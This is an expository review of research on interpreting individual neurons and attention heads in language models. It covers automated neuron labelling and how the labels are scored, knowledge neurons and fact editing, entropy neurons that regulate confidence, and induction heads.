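Random sentences seldom had a pattern that both annotators could see, so the patterns in the neurons' lists were mostly real. But random directions, which nobody expects to have a function, produced patterns as often as the neurons did. A clear theme among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses the neuron for that theme. The themes also changed between data sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had 1.

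Part of the explanation is that each data set occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify which data set a sentence came from with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to differ from one data set to the next.

This explains why the themes change, but not why the lists have themes at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute that largely to the way BERT places sentences on similar subjects close together. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, so they share a subject whatever the direction represents. To test this, the researchers measured how closely the distances among the top sentences matched the distances to their nearest neighbours. On a scale that runs to 1, the match was 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is statistically clear, but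 both figures are very low, so this closeness may be only part of the cause.

The results also depended partly on the annotators. One found 40 patterns in 25 lists, while another found 23 in 40 lists. A few odd sentences also recurred across neurons. A question about a lyric on a Dr. Dre album was among the sentences that most strongly activated 56 of the 768 neurons, which may be one reason a neuron could look like a song detector on Quora questions. Still, the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of those questions.

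The study also found that some neurons track something stable. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation and counted common words in each band. In 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band in all four data sets, which would almost never happen by chance. A list of the top ten sentences doesn't show such a trend, because the trend runs through the whole range of activation and the list covers only the highest values.

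The claim that neuron 221 detects song titles therefore does not hold for English text in general, though it might still describe what excites the neuron on Quora questions.

### A label for every neuron of GPT-2 XL

Two years later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to read such lists and label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). Cammarata came up with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, three years before the essay on clean networks. The project also scored every label, so readers no longer had to take the labels on trust.

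In the first step, GPT-2 XL processes tens of thousands of short passages. GPT-4 then receives the passages that activate a given neuron most, with the neuron's activation shown beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short label describing the neuron.

In the second step, simulation, GPT-4 gets the label and some passages without their activations, and predicts the activation for every token. If it assigns a probability of 50% each to 6 and 8, the simulated activation is 7.

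The third step is to correlate the simulated activations with the real ones. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the real activations scores about 0.

The research group EleutherAI discusses faulty labels using the example of a neuron that fires on "stop" after "don't". Suppose GPT-4 has labelled this neuron simply "the word stop", and the label is scored on the passage "Don't stop at that stop".

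| | Don't | stop | at | that | stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The real activations differ from their average by −2, 7, −1, −2 and −2, and the simulated ones by −4, 6, −4, −4 and 6. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 50. The squared differences add up to 62 for the real activations and 120 for the simulated ones, so the score is 50 ÷ √(62 × 120), or 0.58.

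If the last word is "sign" instead, the last simulated activation becomes 0 and the score rises to 0.99. The label is as wrong as before, but the passage no longer contains the word that would reveal the error. EleutherAI concludes that scoring by simulation favours recall. A label that covers all the real firings can correlate well with them even if it is too broad and predicts many others that never happen.

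Most labels still scored badly. The mean score was about 0.15, and scores fell in later layers. Labels accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%), a threshold that requires a correlation of about 0.71. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this percentage as evidence that most neurons are polysemantic. Only about 0.6% of neurons scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these well-explained neurons "not very interesting" in its announcement of the project.

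A neuron can score low because it does several unrelated things, or because GPT-4 wrote a poor label or made poor use of a good one, so we can't take 1.7% as the share of neurons with a main function. GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote, although *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, notes that the human labels also scored low. The neuron might also respond to a single thing that the labeller doesn't recognise. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks entropy, which would look polysemantic to someone who knew little thermodynamics.

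The project also searched for directions, or mixtures of neurons, that GPT-4 could label well. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that these directions had an average score of 0.718 in layer 10, against 0.147 for the neurons. This is weaker evidence that neurons are the wrong thing to label than it looks, because the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, while the neurons were not adjusted. Given the results for BERT's random directions, we also need evidence that the model uses a direction, even when it is easy to label.

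The researchers used correlation as a substitute for a better measure, which took too much compute to run on every neuron. For that measure, they ran GPT-2 XL with the simulated activations in place of the real ones and measured how far its output probabilities moved. They compared this with the movement when the neuron was held at its average activation. The score is 1 if the simulation leaves the output unchanged and 0 if it does no better than the average. An error on a token where the neuron hardly affects the output therefore barely lowers the score. They found that correlation tracked this score reasonably well.

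### A stricter test of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 labels chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, which should have been the most reliable.

In their observational mode, the researchers tested whether a neuron fires on all the inputs that fit its label and on no others. To test whether it fires on inputs that fit, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To test whether it also fires on other inputs, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fitted. They checked the generated sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

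The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. On average, the neuron did not fire on 36% of the inputs that fitted its label, and half of its firings were on inputs that did not fit. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a mention of Wednesday but not on one of Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. OpenAI's score didn't help to pick out the accurate labels among these 300, as its correlation with the combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. All 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and any correlation would be weak in such a narrow band, but the result means that a label scored 0.9 deserves no more trust than one scored 0.8.

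Huang and colleagues explain how a faulty label can score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each label on ten passages, five that excited the neuron strongly, which here would contain "2000", and five chosen at random. If one passage in a hundred mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random ones does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Otherwise, the error has no effect on the score. The observational mode reveals the error because its test sentences come from the label, so about half of them would contain "2001".

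However, "all and only" is the standard for an exclusive claim. The test treats any activation above zero as a firing, so a faint response to "Philadelphia" counts as much as a strong one to "Wednesday". The curve detector 3b:379 would also have scored badly on a count like this. Some of the 300 neurons may well do mainly what their labels describe. The figures refute the exclusive reading of the labels, and they show that the weaker reading, about what a neuron mainly does, needs evidence that OpenAI's score doesn't provide.

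The intervention mode uses a form of activation patching to test whether a neuron carries the concept in its label. For example, GPT-2 XL is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but one neuron is set to the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in this way in any of the tasks tested.

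They also patched groups of neurons, using labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, which make up 27% of all labels. The tasks included unit conversion, verb tenses and the capitals of countries. Patching neurons chosen by their labels had about the same effect as patching neurons chosen at random, with numbers as the one partial exception. Patching neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed those words most closely accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

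A neuron can reliably push towards one answer without being strong enough to change it, so it is not surprising that single neurons failed. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the labels, because the activations contained information about which neurons mattered and GPT-4 lost most of it when turning them into labels. A label such as "numerical values" may also be true of two neurons that do different things, one that registers a number and another that helps compare two numbers. OpenAI had acknowledged this limit. A neuron that fires on full stops could be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences, and it would get the same label either way.

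Some of the wording was also ambiguous. More than 30% of all labels contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes lasagne. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a tester can't know whether a question mark should count for or against it.

### Better labels

Transluce, a research organisation, worked mainly on the quality of the labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, at about five cents per neuron. They replaced the columns of numbers in the prompt with simple marks around the tokens that excited the neuron. (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) had already found that a more natural prompt improved GPT-4's labels.) A model trained to write labels then produced 25 candidates for each neuron, and a second trained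 model simulated the neuron's activations from each candidate so that the researchers could keep the best one.

For one neuron in the last layer, an early candidate label, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01. Another, which listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. Vague labels like the first are common in the GPT-2 XL collection, and choosing among many candidates eliminates them when a precise one is available.

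Choi and colleagues also labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which matters in a model with gated neurons. One neuron has strongly negative activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive ones on phrases like "east coast".

On 100 neurons, the machine's labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise, but averaged three attempts per neuron, compared with the machine's 25. When the team replaced the trained simulator with an ordinary language model, the same labels scored 0.38 and 0.34. The machine's labels still scored higher, but both scores had fallen by more than a third. This dependence on the simulator is another reason not to treat 1.7% as a fact about GPT-2 XL, or to conclude from the means of 0.61 here and 0.15 for GPT-2 XL that neurons had become four times as readable.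 The researchers also point out that a trained simulator may pick up associations between labels and activations that no human reader would see.

They partly addressed the problem that produced the illusion about neuron 221 by drawing examples from both web pages and chat logs, a wider range than any one of the BERT data sets. But they pooled the two sources before ranking, so if one activates a neuron more strongly, its examples can fill the whole list. Ranking each source separately, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, would show whether the neuron has a different theme in each.

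The labels also still mostly describe the strongest activations. For image models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) goes further by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activation, and finds roles that the top examples alone would miss. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues later compared labelling methods in *Beyond Top Activations* by paying online workers to judge the labels, and the weighted-sum method did best. Even so, when a model in the same study simulated activations from that method's labels, limited to one concept each, the correlations with the real activations were only 0.24 for one network and 0.30 for another. Either many of these neurons have no main function that a single concept can capture, or the simulation still loses a lot of information.

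Requiring one phrase per neuron may produce vague labels, since a phrase that covers two unrelated triggers has to be very general. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes this criticism and uses several cooperating agents to describe polysemantic neurons. Labels also depend on the model that writes them. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one unit of GPT-2 Small, both made with OpenAI's method. The label from GPT-4 Turbo is names of people or places, while the one from GPT-5 is a particular NBA player and repeated numerals.

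### Experiments and known answers

The "2001" error persists because ordinary text rarely contains the case that would reveal it, so one remedy is to write that case on purpose. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, in which a language model writes text that fits a label, and the label's score is how much that text raises the neuron's activation. This would catch the "2001" error. It would miss the opposite error, a label that is too narrow, because the generated text stays within the label.

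An agent can search in both directions, since it chooses its own inputs, sees the activations and revises its guess. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced such an agent and a benchmark for testing it. Nobody knows the right label for a real neuron, so a wrong label may score highly because the labeller and the simulator share the same mistake. The benchmark therefore contains more than 2,000 artificial functions whose rules the researchers wrote. Some do arithmetic or alter strings. In others, which imitate neurons, a language model receives a hidden concept, such as road transport, and returns a number near 1 for words associated with it and near 0 for the rest.

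In one run the agent, based on GPT-4, began with six common words, and only "car" got a high value, 0.98. It then tried "bicycle", which got 0.41, and "airplane", which got almost nothing. "Bus" was high, "train" and "boat" were low, and after testing "motorcycle" and "helicopter" the agent settled on ground transport vehicles. The low values for "airplane" and "boat" ruled out the broader label "transport", and neither word would have appeared in a list of top-activating words.

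Even a good experimenter first has to find inputs related to the concept. To score the descriptions, another model used them to pick the one matching input out of three, so guessing would score 0.33. On the functions that imitate neurons, GPT-4 scored 0.56 with only its own experiments. It scored 0.89 with ten prepared examples, two of them relevant, whether or not it also ran experiments. The agents tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", so they never tried words related to a concept like spiders. On functions that map one fact to another, such as a country to its capital, examples and experiments together did best, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.74 for examples alone.

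Overall, the best agent failed on 48% of the functions. It often found the general rule but missed a local exception, as in a function that returns a country's capital except for countries in South America. Such an agent might be quite good at finding a component's main function but bad at establishing that the component does nothing else. The figures date from 2023, and stronger models now do this work, including the agents that wrote Goodfire's descriptions in 2026. The benchmark also tests only concepts that have names, and the concepts a real neuron responds to may not have them.

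Scoring methods, like labels, need to be tested on cases where the answer is known. Oikarinen and Yan (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, made massive changes to the concept labels and found that many common scoring methods gave the same result as before. A score from a method that fails this check can't be evidence for any particular label. One of EleutherAI's newer scores draws passages from the whole range of activations, so it doesn't rely on the strongest examples.

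These repairs all concern what triggers a neuron, so they don't help with the one that fires on full stops. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces a score for descriptions of what happens when researchers intervene on a feature, which helps explain some features that trigger-based methods could not. Neuronpedia has a method that needs less computation. Its prompt shows the labelling model the ten tokens a feature promotes most, alongside the text that activates it. Capitalised words should appear among those ten if the full-stop neuron prepares the model to write a capital letter, but the tokens may not help if the neuron counts sentences, since a count would affect the output only through later layers.

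## Knowledge neurons and confidence neurons

Most of the labels in the previous section describe what makes a neuron fire. Researchers can also look for neurons by their effect on the output. This approach led to claims in 2021 that small groups of neurons in BERT store individual facts, and in 2024 that a few neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 and other models regulate how confident a prediction is. Later tests have greatly narrowed the first claim and mostly confirmed the second.

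### Neurons for single facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied the neurons in BERT's 12 MLP layers, each of which has 3,072. (Neuron 221 was a coordinate of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron.) They wrote each fact as a subject, relation and object (Ireland, capital, Dublin) and turned it into a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They then scored every neuron by its contribution to the right answer.

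Let a be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let P(z) be the probability of the right answer when the researchers set that activation to z and leave everything else alone. The score is

a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here P′ is the slope of P, the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. As α runs from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral averages the slope along the way. This method is called integrated gradients. The slope at the normal value alone could mislead, because a neuron that has already raised the probability close to 1 can't raise it much further. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by adding up the slopes at 20 evenly spaced points.

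For a single neuron, the exact integral equals P(a) − P(0). If the right answer has a probability of 0.50 normally and 0.38 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.12. So the score estimates how much ablating the neuron would change the answer's probability.

A neuron could also score highly because it handles the grammar of one sentence. To filter out such neurons, the researchers used an average of nearly nine wordings per fact. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They first kept the neurons selected in at least 70% of the wordings, then raised or lowered this threshold until the facts in a relation had between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore partly a product of the procedure. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons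 on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

Zeroing the activations of a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. These are proportional changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35. When the researchers instead chose neurons for their high activations, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%.

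Because the score already measures the effect of ablation, some drop was close to guaranteed. A test on new web text is more independent. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the object (with the object blanked out), and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences that called Dublin the capital, and weakly to one that called it an iconic destination.

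Dai and colleagues also tried to change the model's facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer was the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

These results show that the neurons influence the answer, but a neuron could raise the probability of "Dublin" without storing the fact. It might pass on a signal from an earlier layer, or raise the probability of capital cities in general.

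### Knowledge or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on the grammatical choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. In BERT, they found one singular neuron and one plural neuron. The search identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that". It did not identify either neuron for words of the opposite number. The grammar neurons were about as localised as the fact neurons and lay in the same upper layers.

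Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, such as "both" and "several", although the search had not used them. The probability of "scattered" fell too. That word occurs more often with plurals, but it can also describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to appear together rather than grammatical number.

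The effects were also too small to reliably change the models' output. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another group's evaluation in which Dai's editing method succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and data set.

Another editing method, ROME, changes the weights of a whole MLP layer. It is far more reliable and succeeded on more than 96% of the facts in Niu and colleagues' tests. But its edits did not carry over to related prompts, as a change of knowledge should. After an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". In another case, the edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues therefore say that MLP layers hold "token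 expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

The strength of this evidence against knowledge neurons depends on what we mean by knowledge. A network might store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada, so editing one would leave the other unchanged even though both were real memories. The grammar result doesn't depend on that definition, and it shows that the search finds neurons that influence a word, whatever the reason.

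In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found a more extreme case in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The method picked out largely the same neurons for 20 prompts about different facts, and eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs, which affect where drivers go but don't contain the destinations.

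The rise is unexpected because, by Dai's formula, zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability of the right answer. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly or the ranking counted large effects in both directions. Filtering by paraphrase would not remove neurons that appear for every prompt. But BERT's neurons for different relations hardly overlap, so this result from one layer of another model may not apply to them. Balogh does not settle whether it does.

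Other studies suggest that a single fact may be the wrong unit for describing what a neuron does. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons in two Llama-2 models that help recall many facts sharing a relation, such as who a company's chief executive is. Deactivating more of these neurons impairs recall of more facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) finds early-layer neurons that give the model access to many kinds of facts about a particular person or other entity, though it does not find such neurons for every entity.

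### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Dai and colleagues treated successful editing as support for their claim about location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption behind this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using whole MLP layers instead of single neurons. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", until the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's lost probability this recovered. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's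 probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

If editing works best where the fact is stored, editing success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, their correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

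ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was still unexplained, but the tracing results accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points.

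They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing and editing would then test different things. Whether an edit succeeds or fails doesn't show whether the fact was stored in the edited layer.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026) is at least a partial exception. It examines how to remove information about people from models that handle images and text. Updating the MLP layers that ranked highest in causal tracing removed much of this information and left other abilities largely intact. Updating random or low-ranked layers removed it only by severely damaging those abilities. But tracing also pointed strongly to the attention layers, and updating those removed almost none of the information.

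All these studies lack a known right answer. *LACUNA* (2026) explains that checking one attribution method against another only shows whether the two agree. Its testbed avoids this problem by fixing where the knowledge will go before the model is trained on the data.

The evidence still supports the claim that BERT has small groups of neurons that noticeably raise the probability of particular answers and respond more to text expressing the corresponding fact. It doesn't show that those neurons store the fact, let alone that BERT can recall it only through them. By 2026, researchers had found that Llama 3.1 8B recalls facts through several readable paths.

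### Universal neurons in GPT-2

The first strong evidence for confidence neurons came from a search for neurons that develop in every copy of a model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other copies. They then took each neuron's best correlation, subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer, and called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

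In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with about 4% in a small one. Most of the universal neurons were easy to describe. Some fire on a particular letter and words that begin with it, some after a comma, and some on medical text. The researchers took the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviour. But a neuron can have a clear function in one copy even if another copy divides that function among several neurons, so these figures don't show how many neurons have a main function.

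Labelling a neuron by what triggers it can also be badly misleading, as some universal neurons show. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the last few layers that make a class of tokens, such as years, less likely, but that fire most often when the next token does belong to that class. A neuron labelled "years" may be there to keep the model from being too sure that a year comes next.

### How a neuron can change confidence

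Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that has them is presumably useful. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at the neurons with the largest weights. Neuron 945 in the medium-sized model ranked 15th, yet according to the logit lens it favoured almost no token over any other, and its effect on the vocabulary was the most even of any neuron in the model. It also could not act through later layers, because it is in the last one.

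It does have one other route. Before the unembedding U turns the residual stream x into scores, the model normalises the stream:

scores = U · (x − mean of x) ÷ (standard deviation of x)

The standard deviation grows with the length of the vector. Suppose the stream has length 10 once its mean is removed, and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, in a direction that U ignores. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Normalisation then divides by twice as much as before, so every score halves.

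In an example with three invented tokens, the model turns each token's score into a probability by raising e to the power of that score and dividing by the sum of all three results.

| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Cork | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| Galway | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The order stays the same, but the model gives Dublin a lower probability. Entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits, which is why this is called an "entropy neuron". Adding 10 to every score would not have changed the probabilities.

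Gurnee and colleagues tested this by forcing neuron 945 to a range of activations and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As its activation rose, the divisor and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy. But they cautioned that forcing activations doesn't show how the model normally uses the neuron, and in some cases raising its activation lowered the entropy.

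### Isolating the route

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, selected six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for their large weights and small direct effect on the scores. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding almost erases about a dozen of them. The six neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions.

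To test whether the neurons act through normalisation, the researchers ablated each one in two ways. First they replaced its activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the loss, the total effect. Then they did the same but held the normalisation's divisor at its original value, so that only the neuron's direct effect on the scores remained. The share that passes through normalisation is

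1 − direct effect ÷ total effect

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 normally and by 0.002 with the divisor frozen, 80% of the effect depends on the divisor. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for the entropy neurons. The share that depends on the divisor was around 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Rescaling is therefore a real function of the entropy neurons in Pythia and Gemma, but it accounts for less than half of their effect.

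Entropy neurons are a tiny minority, but their exact number depends on the cutoff, since their properties are matters of degree. Stolfo and colleagues examined six of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) takes, from the neurons with large weights, the ten whose effects are spread most evenly across tokens.

On ordinary text, the strongest of the six, neuron 2378, works as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

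In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later removed this route by replacing the changing divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant and briefly retraining them. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons still had the weights typical of entropy neurons. Ablating them raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one. In a control model that had the extra training but kept its normalisation, ablation still raised the loss, but less than in the original.

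The altered model was also overconfident, with its average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think this drop is too large for the disabled neurons alone to explain. Stolfo and colleagues had already found another kind of neuron that affects confidence by raising or lowering each token's score according to how common the token is. Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence between models either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* finds nearly the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although the two versions differ in confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that some sparse-autoencoder features in the ignored directions shift entropy through normalisation while others hardly do, so a feature's location alone doesn't establish its function.

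### Why one claim fared better

The entropy neuron claim held up largely because it included a mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues saw in the weights that neuron 945 had almost no direct way to affect the prediction, so its effect had to go through normalisation. They could therefore predict that raising the activation would spread out the probabilities without reordering them, which the experiment could have disproved. Freezing the normalisation divisor then tested this route separately from any other.

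Dai and colleagues also had a mechanism in mind. They regarded an MLP layer as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights recognise a prompt and its output weights supply the answer. But their main tests measured only whether the answer's probability changed, and it would also change if the neurons were relaying a signal or adjusting the model's confidence.

Neuron 2910, one of the eight that repeatedly appeared in Balogh's search for knowledge neurons, is also one of Stolfo and colleagues' six entropy neurons. Balogh used the neurons' output vectors to place it in a group that pushes the output towards common words such as "the" and "and". For an entropy neuron, the output vector shows only the direct effect and misses the rescaling. Some of the 8-point rise that Balogh measured could therefore be a change in confidence. Repeating the ablation with the divisor frozen would show how much.

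It is less clear what activates entropy neurons than what they do. The best evidence comes from repeated text, where a model can become very sure of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues fed 100-token passages to GPT-2 Small twice in a row. On the second pass, holding neuron 2378's activation down to its earlier average cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Its activation fell sharply when they disabled the attention heads that detect repetition. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up this connection by examining the neurons' role when a text contradicts what the model learned in training.

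## Induction heads

In GPT-2 Small, induction heads are the attention heads that detect repetition and so influence the entropy neurons. They perform the best-known function researchers have attributed to attention heads. When a token A appears for the second time, an induction head finds the token B that followed A the first time and makes the model more likely to predict B next. For example, if a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

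Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021, in small transformers without MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues made two claims about them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The narrow claim is that induction heads complete repeated patterns, whatever the tokens are. The broad claim is that they account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text, including examples in the prompt, to improve its predictions without changing its weights. The narrow claim is now well established, but whether the broad one holds depends heavily on what researchers count as in-context learning.

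### How the two heads work

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. An induction head can't do this alone. A head's attention is determined by comparing a query from the current position with a key from every position it can attend to. In the first layer, the key at position 3 can encode that the token there is C, but not that B came before it.

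A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. At each position, it attends to the preceding token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after A" |

The induction head then acts at position 5. Its query carries the current token, B, and its keys carry what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is position 3, marked "after B". The head attends there and copies the token, C, which raises C's logit. Position 2 contains B but doesn't match, because the query is compared with each token's predecessor.

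The weight on each position is proportional to e raised to its match score. If position 3 scores 6 and the other four positions score 0, position 3 gets e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 4), or 99% of the attention. If it scores only 2, it gets 65%, and the head copies a blend of tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that with this softer matching the circuit can make smoothed estimates like those of older statistical language models, which combined evidence from longer and shorter contexts. Strict match-and-copy is a limiting case. The proof covers what the circuit can compute, so it doesn't establish how soft the matching is in any particular trained model.

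Induction heads can also be wired differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after that copy. The term "induction head" therefore refers to a behaviour that more than one mechanism can produce.

### Evidence for the narrow claim

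Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they test on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens rule out help from word patterns that the model memorised in training. If the sequence has n tokens before it repeats, the usual prefix-matching score is

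(1 ÷ (n − 1)) × Σᵢ A(n + i, i + 1)

where i runs from 1 to n − 1 and A(n + i, i + 1) is the attention from the i-th token of the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the head's attention goes where induction requires.

Under this definition, induction heads necessarily complete repeated random sequences. Researchers needed evidence that the two-head mechanism produces this behaviour and that models rely on it. Elhage and colleagues had read the mechanism from the weights of a small model, and Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, later found a fairly simple weight structure behind it in two-layer transformers. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), removing both previous-token heads cut an induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01, as expected if those heads supply the keys.

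*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models rely on induction heads. With all of these heads set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

There is also evidence about why induction heads develop, which is rare for any component. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model with HAPAX, a method that leaves out of the loss every token the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier match. The model still reads these tokens, 31.7% of the total, but isn't trained to predict them. In an ordinary model with the same design, 12 of the 128 heads reached a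 prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model.

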